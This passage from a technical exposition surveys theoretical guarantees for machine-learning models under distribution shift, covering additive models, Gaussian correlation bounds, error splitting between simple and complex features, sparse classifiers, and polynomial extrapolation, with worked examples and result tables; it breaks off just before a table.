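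The true τ for that table is 3.125, the same as C, so additivity doesn't improve the worst case. The worst additive error is positive on warm wet days, equally negative on cold dry days, which are the two kinds of day that are rare in the west, and zero on the rest. Additivity rules out model A, which was wrong only on warm wet days, but it doesn't rule out this error.

The theorem requires less information about the target than the ratio bound does. λ₂ depends only on the source, and R only on the marginals, so developers don't need to know the joint distribution of the features in deployment. But the bound can be much too pessimistic for a particular target. It is infinite for any disconnected source, even if Q equals P and τ is therefore 1.

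### Connections that are too weak

The guarantee is of little use when the graph is connected only by very rare combinations. Suppose 1% of training days are cold and dry, 49.5% are cold and wet, and 49.5% are warm and dry. An error of 1 on cold dry days adds only 0.01 to the source error but causes an error of size 1 on warm wet days. If the target consists only of warm wet days, τ is about 104, and Theorem 3.1 gives a limit of about 204.

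Economists have the same problem when they explain wages as the sum of a worker effect and a firm effect. Workers and firms are the points of a graph, and each job is a link. Workers who change employers connect the firms, so if few workers move, the graph is weakly connected or splits into separate parts. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, explain that effects in separate parts have no common scale, and that researchers usually analyse only the largest part. The number of zero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian equals the number of parts. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) recommends using a standard search algorithm to find the parts before estimating anything.

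Jochmans and Weidner also relate λ₂ to the Cheeger constant, c, which is small when the graph is easy to cut in two. Each way of dividing the points into two groups gives a fraction, which is the weight of the links between the groups divided by the total weight of links at the points in the lighter group. Links with both ends in the lighter group count twice in that total. The Cheeger constant is the smallest of these fractions, and λ₂ is between c²/2 and 2c. With 1% cold dry days, c is 0.01 and λ₂ is 0.0198, close to its upper limit of 0.02.

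Weak links also magnify the effect of noise in the labels. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) likewise connects eigenvalues near zero with large estimation errors. Jochmans and Weidner found that connections in a network of elementary-school teachers in North Carolina were so weak that the usual standard errors for teachers' effects were about 40% too small on average. The estimates also overstated the differences between teachers. A network of British occupations was much better connected, and the usual approximations were quite accurate. So λ₂ can be worth calculating even if the model will only be used on familiar inputs.

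### Three or more features

Dong and Ma extend the theorem to k features with finitely many values. The bound becomes kR/λ_k, where λ_k is the k-th smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix. The k − 1 smallest eigenvalues are always 0, because constants can move between the k functions in k − 1 independent ways without changing their sum.

With more than two features, the training data may not determine an additive function even if the graph for each pair of features is connected. Suppose three features take the values 0 and 1, and the training data contain only the combinations (0,0,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1). For each pair of features, three of the four possible combinations appear, so all three pairwise graphs are connected. But the additive function x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is 0 on all the training data and 2 at (1,1,0). An additive function of three such features has four free parameters, and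 three training combinations can't determine them.

In general, the training data determine an additive function at a new combination exactly when that combination's list of indicators is a weighted sum of the lists for observed combinations. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, call the set of such combinations the discrete affine hull. Their running example uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. Training includes three of the four groups, and the weights for the missing one are +1, −1 and +1, as in the lightning example.

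Mahajan and colleagues apply the rule to a different kind of model, in which the log-probability of an image, given its attributes, is a sum of one term per attribute plus a constant that depends on the combination. They consider it restrictive to assume instead that each combination of attributes produces a single output by addition. Under their assumption about log-probabilities, they prove that a model that is exactly right on the training groups is also right on every group in the discrete affine hull, and that no such guarantee is possible outside it.

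The same limit appears in biology, where researchers want to predict how new treatments affect cells. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) assumes that treatments shift a cell's hidden state additively. The observed treatments then determine the effects of their linear combinations. In the paper's counterexample, training includes two treatments but not a third, whose effect remains undetermined.

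### Features on a continuous scale

Temperature and pressure have no fixed list of values, so the graph has infinitely many points. Dong and Ma handle this case by assuming that the features are normally distributed in pairs. Their Theorem 3.2 requires that every feature has the same marginal distribution under P and Q, and that any two features together have a two-dimensional normal distribution. Then

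τ ≤ d / λ_min,

where d is the number of features and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix under P. Each fᵢ can be any function with a finite mean square.

Any function of a normal variable with a finite mean square is a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of curves of increasing degree that starts with a constant, a straight line and a parabola. If two features have correlation ρ, their Hermite polynomials of degree n have correlation ρⁿ, and polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. Since |ρ| is less than 1, curved functions of two features are less correlated than the features themselves. Errors in different features therefore cancel most completely under P when the errors are straight lines.

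The rest of the proof resembles the one for the table. The source error splits into one term for each degree, and the term for degree n depends on the correlation matrix with every entry raised to the power n. Dong and Ma show that this operation never lowers the smallest eigenvalue. So, setting the constants aside, the source error is at least λ_min times the sum of the mean squares of the separate parts. The target error is at most d times that sum. This upper bound uses only the marginals of Q, so Q doesn't need to be normal.

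For example, suppose two features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 in training and 0 in use. Then λ_min is 0.1, so the bound is 20. The worst error is proportional to x₁ − x₂, whose mean square is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2 in training and 2 in use, so τ is 10. Allowing arbitrary curves does not raise τ here, because the worst error is linear.

The density ratio is unbounded for this shift because the target is wider than the source along the direction x₁ − x₂. The chi-square divergence is infinite too, because it is finite only if the target's variance in that direction is less than twice the source's, and here it is ten times the source's. The table compares these measures for different correlations in training when the features are independent in use.

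| Correlation in training | Largest density ratio | χ² | Bound from Theorem 3.2 | True τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | infinite | 0.14 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | infinite | infinite | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | infinite | infinite | 20 | 10 |
| 0.99 | infinite | infinite | 200 | 100 |

The bound is always twice the true value in this example, but it can be nearly exact in others. For the earlier shift in correlation from −0.9 to 0.9, τ is 19, the same as for linear models, and the bound is 20.

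The normality assumption is somewhat weaker than it looks. Each fᵢ can be any function, so replacing a feature with its logarithm, or any other invertible transformation of it, doesn't change τ. The features therefore only need to be jointly normal in pairs after each has been transformed separately. Incomes might meet this condition, but daily rainfall doesn't, because it is exactly zero on many days and no invertible transformation can spread those zeros into a normal distribution.

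Without some assumption of this kind, a correlation matrix with a large λ_min does not guarantee a bound on τ. Let x₁ be a standard normal variable and let x₂ = x₁² in training. The two features are uncorrelated, so λ_min is 1 and the formula would give a bound of 2. But the additive error x₁² − x₂ is zero on every training input. If the features keep the same marginals but become independent in use, that error is no longer zero, so τ is infinite. The correlation matrix misses this because it measures only linear relationships, while the terms of an additive error can also cancel through nonlinear ones.

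### Interactions within two groups

Theorem 3.3 covers a richer model, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are now groups of features that can interact in any way within their group. Dong and Ma assume that the features are jointly normal with mean zero under both P and Q, that each group has the same distribution under both, and that features in the same group are uncorrelated with variance 1. The bound is then 2/λ_min, however many features each group has. The last assumption is a mild restriction. If no feature is an exact linear function of the others in its group, we can satisfy it by replacing the features in each group with linear combinations of them, which doesn't change the model class.

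Matching the groups is a stronger requirement than matching single features. If temperature and humidity are in the same group, their joint distribution has to be the same in training and in use. Only the relationship between the groups may change.

To prove the theorem, Dong and Ma rotate each group so that each new feature is correlated with at most one new feature in the other group. The problem then separates into pairs, and the Hermite argument applies to each. With three groups, the rotation that pairs the first group's features with the second's generally doesn't pair them with the third's, so the proof covers only two groups. Dong and Ma leave open whether similar guarantees hold for more general model classes.

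### A simulation with additive labels

The simulation by Dong and Ma from the previous section used two groups of 256 features, each with the same distribution in the source and the target. A random rotation matched directions in one group to directions in the other, with a correlation of 0.9 between matched directions, and the target used a different rotation from the source. λ_min was therefore 0.1, which gives a bound of 20.

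The true function was the sum of two random two-layer networks, one for each group, with 128 neurons each. The labels had no noise, and every training step used new examples, so the loss measured the error function directly. The additive model had one 512-neuron network for each group. The unrestricted model was a single network that received all 512 features. Its main version had 1,024 neurons, so it could represent everything the additive model could.

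| Model | Source loss | Target loss | Target ÷ source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.00100 | 0.00118 | 1.2 |
| Unrestricted, 256 neurons | 0.26957 | 0.87590 | 3.2 |
| Unrestricted, 512 neurons | 0.01688 | 0.07774 | 4.6 |
| Unrestricted, 1,024 neurons | 0.00105 | 0.01235 | 11.8 |
| Unrestricted, 2,048 neurons | 0.00129 | 0.01395 | 10.8 |
| Unrestricted, penalty on absolute weights | 0.00116 | 0.00899 | 7.8 |
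| Unrestricted, penalty on squared weights | 0.00142 | 0.01623 | 11.4 |

The unrestricted model with 1,024 neurons trained for 235 passes instead of 200 to reach a similar source loss. Its target loss was still about ten times that of the additive model. Penalising absolute weights, which encourages a network to drop connections, reduced the target loss by about a quarter, while penalising squared weights increased it.

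The network with 256 neurons could represent the true function exactly, since that function has 128 neurons for each group, 256 in all. Dong and Ma conclude from the network's high source loss that it can't, but training must have failed to find the function.

The results support using an additive model when the true function is additive. They don't test the worst case, because the additive model's loss grew by a factor of 1.2, far below the limit of 20. The true function was additive by design, so the simulation can't show how often real problems have this form.

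### Additive predictions without the guarantee

Some models give additive predictions on new combinations even though they aren't additive on the combinations in their training data. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) studies kernel models in which the similarity between two inputs reflects which components they share. On a training pair, the prediction is the sum of a term for each component, f₁ and f₂, and a term for the pair. On a pair that never occurred in training, the pair term is missing, so the prediction is f₁ + f₂.

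This doesn't give such models the guarantee that additive ones have. In the lightning example, the pair terms can account for any part of the labels on the three kinds of training day, so a perfect fit on those days no longer forces the prediction for warm wet days to equal f(2,2) − f(1,2) + f(1,1). For the guarantee to hold, the model has to be additive on the training data too.

No additive model has a guarantee for single feature values that are missing from training. If the source contains no temperatures above 30 °C, f₁ can take any value there, and τ is infinite if the target includes such days. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) proves that certain additive image generators can still produce new images by recombining factors that each appeared in training, which the paper calls "Cartesian-product extrapolation".

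Researchers can study many genes singly but only a small share of the possible pairs, so experiments that alter two genes at once are a practical way to test predictions on new combinations. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines at predicting how changing one or two genes affects the activity of others. None of the seven beat the baselines.

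*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, reports that many other benchmarks give the same result. But some newer ones use measures on which large models do better, and the review describes the question as open. A simple model can outperform a flexible one because the data are too noisy or too scarce for the flexible one, so these comparisons are only weak evidence that gene effects are additive.

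## When some features shift more than others

Dong and Ma's bound for additive models on tables of values depends on the largest marginal ratio of any feature, so one badly shifted feature raises the bound for the whole model. This bound is too pessimistic if the model has learned that feature's effect very accurately. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound that splits the error in two and multiplies each part by the shift in the features that part depends on. Aaronson and colleagues study models that ignore most features.

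### Splitting the error

Simchowitz and colleagues use the example of a four-legged robot that carries loads over different terrain. Suppose a model predicts the robot's energy use as f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where x₁ is the weight of the load and x₂ is a camera image of the ground. The effect of weight may be nearly linear, while the effect of the ground may take a large neural network to learn. The robot then moves to a site with similar ground but much heavier loads.

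If the true function is additive too, the error is h = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂). Training may not determine the two parts separately. If heavy loads mostly went over smooth ground in training, the model can overstate the effect of weight and understate the energy needed on smooth ground, and the two mistakes largely cancel. So h₁ can be large even when the predictions are good. To deal with this, the proof takes the portion of h₁ that x₂ predicts,

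β(x₂) = E_P[h₁(x₁) | x₂],

and moves it to the second part. The error becomes h = a + b, with a = h₁ − β and b = h₂ + β.

At each value of x₂, b is fixed and a averages to zero under P. The cross term therefore vanishes, and

E_P[h²] = E_P[a²] + E_P[b²].

The cross term need not vanish under Q, but (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b². Since a depends on both features, its mean square can grow by a factor of up to C, the largest density ratio for the whole input. But b depends on x₂ alone, so it can grow only by C₂, the largest density ratio for x₂ on its own. Since E_P[b²] is at most the whole source error, this gives

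E_Q[h²] ≤ 2(C · E_P[a²] + C₂ · E_P[h²]).

Suppose C is 100 because heavy loads were rare in training, and C₂ is 2. The source error is 0.01, and the simple part a contributes 0.0001 of it. The standard bound gives 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. The refined bound gives 2 × (100 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.06.

The improvement depends on how small the share of the error from the simple part, a, is. If a contributed 0.001, the limit would be 0.24, and if it contributed half of the source error, the limit would be 1.04, slightly worse than the standard bound. We can't work out this share from the source error alone, so the rest of the theory is about why it should be small.

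### Why the simple part is learned faster

The theory covers ordinary least-squares training, which picks the pair (f₁, f₂) with the smallest average squared error on the training examples. Compare this pair with another in which f₁ is exactly right and the second function is f₂ + β. The error of the second pair is b, so the two pairs differ by exactly a. If the second pair is also available to the learner, it can't fit the training examples better than the pair that training chose. Expanding the squares gives

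average of a² ≤ 2 · average of (a · noise) − 2 · average of (a · b),

where the averages are over the training examples and the noise is the label minus its expected value.

The first term on the right is the usual effect of noise, and depends mainly on how complex the simple class is. The product a · b averages to zero under P, so its average over the training examples is only a chance fluctuation. This fluctuation is at most roughly s · r, where s is the typical size of a and r measures how hard the complex class is to learn. If the fluctuation were the only term on the right, s² would be at most about s · r, so s would be at most about r. The error of the simple part would then be at most about r², which is much smaller than r because r is small.

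The argument requires f₂ + β to belong to the class of functions available for the second part, at least when the chosen pair already fits well. This condition, which Simchowitz and colleagues call conditional completeness, means that the complex class must be rich enough to compensate for any error in f₁ that is predictable from x₂. (They print the condition with f₂ − β, but the comparison requires f₂ + β. For most natural classes the sign makes no difference.)

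If the features are independent in training, β is a constant, so the class only has to allow adding constants. If both functions are linear and the features are jointly normal, β is linear and the condition also holds. But if both functions are linear and x₁ is x₂² plus noise, β is a parabola, which a linear f₂ can't represent. Using a simpler class for f₂ can therefore break the guarantee.

With n training examples, the resulting theorem bounds the target error, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

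C · (rate₁ + r₂² + σ²/n) + C₂ · rate₂.

Here rate₁ and rate₂ are the usual bounds on squared error for learning each class, r₂ is the r from the argument above, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The standard analysis would also multiply rate₂ by C.

The rates depend on how many functions it takes to approximate every member of a class to within ε. For a class with d parameters, the logarithm of this number grows like d · log(1/ε), and the rate is d/n. For richer classes, the logarithm grows like ε^(−p). For functions of q features with s bounded derivatives, p is q/s. The table gives the rates for three values of p, with the numbers for a million examples in brackets.

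| Complexity of the second class | rate₂ | r₂² |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | n^(−2/3) (0.0001) | 1/n (0.000001) |
| p = 2 | n^(−1/2) (0.001) | 1/n (0.000001) |
| p = 4 | n^(−1/4) (0.03) | n^(−1/2) (0.001) |

Suppose f₁ has five parameters, the second class has p = 2, and σ² = 1. With C = 100, C₂ = 2 and a million examples, the standard analysis gives about 0.1 and the refined one about 0.003. Both figures omit constants, so only their ratio means much.

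If the second class also has a fixed number of parameters, the theorem offers no improvement, because rate₂ is then about as small as r₂². Simchowitz and colleagues get a smaller improvement in this case by assuming hypercontractivity, which means that errors cannot concentrate on rare inputs. With 10 parameters in the simple part, 10,000 in the complex part, and the same n, C and C₂, the limit falls from about 1.0 to 0.3, again ignoring constants.

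Squared rates like r₂² also appear in double machine learning, a causal inference method for estimating one effect in the presence of a complicated second function. That method needs a separate step to estimate the second function, while this theorem applies to ordinary training. However, the bound for double machine learning depends only on the shift in x₁, not on the joint ratio C.

### When the joint ratio is infinite

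So far the bound needs a finite C, but only to limit how much the mean square of a can grow. Simchowitz and colleagues replace C with the largest growth over the functions f₁ that the class allows. This applies the idea behind the restricted error ratio τ to one part of the error.

If x₁ and x₂ are independent in training, β is constant and a depends on x₁ alone. The marginal ratio of x₁ can then replace C, however the features are paired in use. For example, suppose the robot's training pairs weights and slopes at random, but at the new site each weight always occurs with one particular slope. If both features are continuous, C is infinite. But if weight and slope each have the same distribution at both sites, the target error is at most twice the source error.

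When f₁ is linear, only the spread of x₁ matters. Suppose a drug trial gives each patient either 0 or 100 mg by coin flip, and doctors later prescribe doses spread evenly between 0 and 100 mg. Practically no later patient gets a dose used in the trial, so C is infinite. But a is proportional to x₁ − 50, whose mean square is 2,500 in the trial and 833 in use, so this part of the error shrinks to a third. If later doses were spread evenly up to 200 mg, it would grow by a factor of 2.3. Both figures hold only if the true effect of the dose is linear over the whole range.

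For general f₁, the chi-square bound can stand in for the ratio bound if a and b are never larger than some M. Applying it to the two parts separately gives

E_Q[h²] ≤ 2E_P[h²] + 2M(√(χ² · E_P[a²]) + √(χ₂² · E_P[b²])),

where χ² measures the shift in the whole input and χ₂² the shift in x₂ alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove essentially this. With M = 1, χ² = 100, χ₂² = 1 and the errors from the robot example, the limit is 0.42, compared with 1.01 from the ordinary chi-square bound. The gain is smaller than before because the errors are under square roots. Inputs outside the support of P still make χ² infinite, but the threshold bound also works when applied to the two parts separately.

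### Experiments with simple and complex features

To test the idea on neural networks, Simchowitz and colleagues first decided which feature was simpler. They trained a separate model on a task involving each feature, with no shift, and called a feature simpler if the model's error on new data was closer to its training error. They then shifted one feature at a time and measured how the main model's performance changed.

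| Main task | Simpler feature | More complex feature |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a sum of two random networks | First group of inputs: gap of 0.000025 | Second group: gap of 0.000049 or 0.000078 |
| Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Background: 100% in training, 96% on new images | Bird type: 100%, then 88% |
| Classify land use in satellite images | World region: 74%, then 69% | Land use: 71%, then 59% |
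| Combine two attributes of a face | Baldness: 99.1%, then 98.8% | Big lips: 80.0%, then 71.6% |
| Push an object with a robot arm | Mass of the object: error of 0.081 | Damping of the joints: error of 0.237 |

In these tasks, performance changed less when the simpler feature shifted.

The first task is closest to the theory. Each group of inputs came from two normal clusters, with only 1% from the first cluster in training. The researchers then raised that share to as much as 99% for one group at a time. At 99%, C is about 99 whichever group changes, but C₂ is 1 if only the simple group changes and 99 if only the complex one does, so the refined bound predicts the difference they found. An unrestricted network that received both groups together behaved the same way, which the theory doesn't explain.

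The bird and satellite tasks are weaker evidence because the complex feature is also the label. If a classifier gets 95% of landbirds and 75% of waterbirds right, its accuracy falls as waterbirds become more common, even though it is no worse at recognising either kind. Changing the background doesn't alter the mix of labels in this way.

The two features play more equal roles in the face task. In one version, the task was to predict whether exactly one of the two attributes was present, a rule that is symmetric in the attributes and isn't additive. The result also held for a second pair, pale skin and narrow eyes. In the robot task, the errors of 0.081 and 0.237 come from the training data, so they measure how hard each feature was to fit, not how well the fit carried over to new data.

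### Models that use only a few features

If neither the model nor the true function depends on a feature, a shift in that feature alone is harmless, however large. Aaronson and colleagues build a guarantee for classifiers on this observation. They call a function k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n available features.

Suppose the true rule is k-sparse, and the learner chooses any k-sparse classifier from its class that fits all m training examples. Let A be the set of features that the true rule or the learned classifier uses, so A has at most 2k members. The guarantee requires

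m ≥ c · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε)),

where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the classifiers available for any given choice of k features. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of target inputs, for every Q that has the same joint distribution as P on A. The other features can change in any way at all.

The proof handles the shift and the search over features in separate steps. Whether the learned classifier and the true rule disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. The inputs where they disagree therefore have the same total probability under P and Q, so the target error equals the source error.

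The remaining step is to bound the source error, and the classical theorem does this using the VC dimension of the whole class. There are at most n^k ways to choose the features, and each choice gives a class with VC dimension at most d. If M such classes together can label D inputs in all 2^D ways, at least one of them must produce 2^D/M or more of the labelings. A class with VC dimension d can't produce that many when D is large. Aaronson and colleagues show that D is at most 4d + 10 ln M, which is 4d + 10k ln n here. With k = 3, the second term is 207 for a thousand features and 414 for a million, so irrelevant features add little to the amount of data required.

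The distributions on A don't have to match exactly. If the ε-weight ratio for those features is at least r, the theorem holds with rε in place of ε, so learning needs roughly 1/r times as many examples.

The first step also works for squared error. In the earlier example of 100 independent features that each became slightly less variable, C was 37,600. If the true function and the model each use three features, the error depends on at most six. The density ratio for six features is at most 1.9, so the target error is at most 1.9 times the source error.

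### Why the features of the true rule are not enough

A learned rule can fail in deployment even when P and Q match on the features that determine the label. Aaronson and colleagues show this with the yellow-pixel example, where the true rule is f = x₁ and the learned one is h = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. If x₂ (the pixel) is always 0 in training and always 1 in deployment, h goes from always right to always wrong, even though x₁ has the same distribution as before.

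Setting k = 1 excludes h, while k = 2 allows it. A smaller k gives more protection, but the true rule is then more likely to need more features than the class permits. If the true rule is x₁ XOR x₂ and the model predicts x₁, the same shift makes every prediction wrong.

Developers can check only part of the condition. They can list the features their model uses and compare the distributions of those features in unlabelled data from both places, but they can't do the same for the true rule because they don't know which features it uses.

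The condition also applies to the joint distribution on A, so matching marginals are not enough. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be fair coin flips that are always equal in training but independent in use. If the truth is x₁ and the model predicts x₂, the marginals stay the same, but the model is wrong half the time in use. Both rules use a single feature, so preferring sparse models doesn't help to pick the right one. The results for additive models, by contrast, allow the combinations of feature values to change as long as the training data are connected.

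However, this guarantee can still apply when τ is infinite. Even the class of 1-sparse classifiers includes some that use only the yellow pixel, so τ is infinite for this class, as it was for linear models. The sparse guarantee depends on the particular classifier learned, so it still covers any classifier that ignores the pixel, provided the true rule ignores it too.

The theorem applies to any sparse classifier that fits, but doesn't provide a way to find one. Trying every set of three features out of a thousand takes about 170 million attempts, and trying every set of ten takes about 3 × 10²³. Aaronson and colleagues leave efficient algorithms as an open problem.

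### Grue and the choice of features

Their starting point was Goodman's puzzle about why people expect emeralds to stay green and not to turn out "grue". They describe each stone by the time t and a feature e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. The ordinary rule is just e. The grue rule is e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards, so it needs both features, and setting k = 1 excludes it. (The training data must include both stones at enough different times that no rule based on the date alone fits.)

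Goodman answered this kind of appeal to simplicity. If "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green afterwards, then people who grew up with the words grue and bleen would find "green" complicated, because they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards. Similarly, one could replace e with a feature e′ that equals e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards. The grue rule is then e′, while the ordinary rule needs both e′ and t, so a learner restricted to one feature would choose the grue rule. The theorem would not justify that choice, because the true rule would no longer be 1-sparse, but no one could detect this from the training data.

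Aaronson and colleagues therefore assume from the outset that the world comes with distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and hearing. Their approach relies heavily on this assumption. A few pixels are not enough to tell a cat from a dog, so the relevant features of a photograph cannot be the raw inputs. Linear models also depend on a choice of features. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that a model is linear only relative to a fixed set of input features. They add that restricting a model helps only when the restriction matches the change that occurs.

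### Directions in place of single features

A rule can rely less on the given features by depending only on a few weighted sums of them. Aaronson and colleagues call a classifier of the form g(Wx) a subspace junta. The matrix W turns the n features into k weighted sums, as the first layer of a neural network does, and g can be nonlinear. Rotating the data changes W but not k. A linear change of features therefore makes no difference, but a nonlinear one, like the change from e to e′, still does.

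The guarantee also holds when A is the set of directions (at most 2k) that the true rule or the learned classifier uses. P and Q must have the same distribution along those directions, but the inputs can change arbitrarily in perpendicular directions.

The search is harder, because there are infinitely many directions to choose from. Even with one fixed g, the VC dimension can be infinite. Let g(u) be 1 if u rounded down is odd and 0 if it is even, and take inputs at distances 2, 4 and 8 along one axis. A direction whose weight on that axis is 0.625, or 0.101 in binary, gives them the labels 1, 0 and 1. The weighted sums are 1.25, 2.5 and 5, which round down to 1, 2 and 5. Each doubling moves the next binary digit of the weight in front of the point, and that digit determines whether the rounded sum is odd or even. The same method works for any number of inputs and any labels, so no amount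 of training data is enough for the guarantee.

To avoid this, they restrict g to rules built from a limited number of polynomial inequalities of limited degree, which include classifiers made from ReLU networks. The VC dimension is then finite but grows in proportion to n instead of log n. For one quadratic inequality in three weighted sums of a thousand features, the bound is about 31,000, compared with about 250 if the rule uses three of the original features. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because even a linear classifier with a threshold of zero has VC dimension n.

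### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tried sparse models on 2024 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They used 81,451 people from California for training and validation, and 58,797 from Texas as the target. They turned each category, such as an occupation, into its own column, which gave 711 columns. Only 287 came from the features usually used for this task.

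The model was logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The experiment covered 17 penalty strengths, with five random splits of the California data for each. The table gives some of the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Columns with non-zero weight | California validation | Texas |
|---|---|---|
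| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas was highest with about 100 columns, and it stayed within a percentage point of accuracy in California up to about 160 columns. With almost no penalty, the gap was over ten points, although validation accuracy in California had barely changed. But a developer who chose the penalty by its California validation score would have kept about 449 columns and lost only 0.6 points in Texas compared with the best model. The large losses came from penalties far weaker than that one.

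The researchers also measured the total variation distance between the two states for each column. The largest distance among the columns in use rose when the number of columns reached around 100, which is about where accuracy in Texas began to fall. They describe this as an association rather than a test of the theorem, because they compared columns one at a time instead of jointly, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

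The way the researchers coded the categories could account for part of the fall. In California, each person has a 1 in exactly one column of each group, such as the group for occupations. The researchers dropped categories that occurred only in Texas, so a Texan in one of these has zeros in the whole group. Adding the same number to every weight in a group and subtracting it from the constant term changes no predictions in California, but it does change the prediction for that Texan. The penalty limits such offsets, so they can be large when there is almost no penalty.

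## Low-degree polynomials outside the training range

Unlike additive models, polynomials can have a guarantee for feature values that never occur in training. A polynomial is a sum of terms such as 3x₁²x₂, and its degree is the largest number of features multiplied together in any term, counting repeats (3 in this case). Two points determine a straight line, and d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d in one feature. A polynomial model that is exactly right on an interval, however short, is therefore right everywhere if the true function is a polynomial too. But a small error on the interval can grow large outside it.

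Kalavasis and colleagues bound this growth for any number of features. If the model and the true function are polynomials of degree at most d, and Q is log-concave, then

E_Q[h²] ≤ C_d · (max dP/dQ)^(2d) · E_P[h²],

where C_d depends only on the degree. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Normal distributions qualify, as do uniform distributions on an interval or a box. Distributions with two separate peaks don't, and neither do heavy-tailed ones, which usually rules out incomes.

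The density ratio here is inverted, so it is large when some inputs are much more common in training than in deployment. The deployment distribution Q can therefore extend far beyond the training data, as long as a reasonable share of its probability remains in the training region.

For example, let P be uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [0, 2]. Half of the target inputs fall outside the training range, so max dQ/dP is infinite, but max dP/dQ is 2. For straight lines, the second-moment matrices give the exact growth factor τ, which is the larger root of λ² − 8λ + 4 = 0. This is 4 + 2√3, about 7.46. The worst error is proportional to x − 0.42, which has a mean square of 0.089 under P and 0.667 under Q.

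The exponent 2d cannot be lower. If Q is uniform on [0, L], then max dP/dQ is L. The error h = x^d has a mean square of 1/(2d + 1) under P and L^(2d)/(2d + 1) under Q, which is larger by a factor of exactly L^(2d).

Some condition on Q is also necessary. Suppose Q is the same as P except that 1% of its probability is spread over [1000, 1001]. Then max dP/dQ is about 1.01, but the error h = x grows by a factor of about 30,000. A log-concave distribution can't have a gap like this.

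### Why the error cannot be small only in training

The proof relies on an inequality that Carbery and Wright published in 2001. For a log-concave Q and a polynomial g of degree k,

Q(|g| ≤ γ) ≤ A · k · (γ / E_Q|g|)^(1/k),

where A is a fixed number. If g is large on average, it can therefore be close to zero only on a set with small probability. Apply this to g = h², which has degree 2d, and write R for max dP/dQ:

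1. Choose γ so that the right-hand side equals 1/(2R). Then h² is at most γ on a set with target probability at most 1/(2R).
2. No set is more than R times as likely under P as under Q, so this set has source probability at most ½.
3. On at least half of the source inputs, h² is therefore above γ, and the source error is at least γ/2.
4. Solving step 1 for γ gives E_Q[h²] ≤ 2(4AdR)^(2d) · E_P[h²].

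Step 2 uses the inverse ratio. The error x − 0.42 is smaller than ¼ in size only on an interval of length ½, which is a quarter of [0, 2] and half of [0, 1]. On the other half of the source inputs, h² is at least 1/16, so the source error is at least 1/32, or 0.031 (its true value is 0.089).

A higher degree weakens the argument because the polynomial can be nearly zero over a wider range. For example, x¹⁰ is below 0.001 for every x between −½ and ½.

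The bound is infinite if a feature is constant in training but varies continuously in use. All the training data then lie on a slice that has zero probability under Q, so max dP/dQ is infinite. A better proof could not make the bound finite, because τ is infinite in this case even for linear models.

### Training and target data with no overlap

If P and Q have no inputs in common, max dP/dQ is infinite as well. Kalavasis and colleagues handle this case with an intermediate distribution μ, which must be log-concave and cover both supports:

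E_Q[h²] ≤ C_d · (max dQ/dμ) · (max dP/dμ)^(2d) · E_P[h²].

The polynomial inequality bounds the error under μ in terms of the error under P, and the ordinary ratio bound does the same from μ to Q. We can choose the μ that gives the smallest bound, and Q no longer has to be log-concave. For example, if P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [2, 3], we can take μ to be uniform on [0, 3]. Both density ratios are then 3, and the bound for straight lines is 27 · C₁. The exact τ is about 50.

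Two normal distributions with different means also need an intermediate distribution, because their density ratio is unbounded in both directions. For variance 1 and means a distance m apart, the paper's intermediate density joins the outer half of each bell curve with a flat stretch between the means. Each normal density is then at most 1 + m/√(2π) times the intermediate density. For a fixed degree, the bound therefore grows as a power of m, whereas the chi-square multiple for linear models grows exponentially in m².

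C_d doesn't depend on the number of features, but the ratios can. If 20 independent features each shift from uniform on [0, 1] to uniform on [0, 2], max dP/dQ is 2²⁰, or about a million. The bound for linear models is then about a trillion times C₁, while the exact τ is only about 65.

One could instead calculate τ for polynomials by treating every term as a feature of a linear model. A degree-3 polynomial in 100 variables has 176,851 terms. In their slides, Kalavasis and colleagues point out that the matrices this produces are poorly understood in high dimensions, so a general bound is hard to get this way.

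### What a higher degree costs

Chebyshev polynomials show how quickly an error can grow outside the training range. Among polynomials of a given degree that stay between −1 and 1 on an interval, the Chebyshev polynomial has the largest magnitude at every point outside it. For the interval [0, 1], the degree-5 Chebyshev polynomial is 16u⁵ − 20u³ + 5u, where u = 2x − 1. At x = 2, u is 3, and the polynomial equals 3,888 − 540 + 15 = 3,363.

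The table returns to the shift from [0, 1] to [0, 2].

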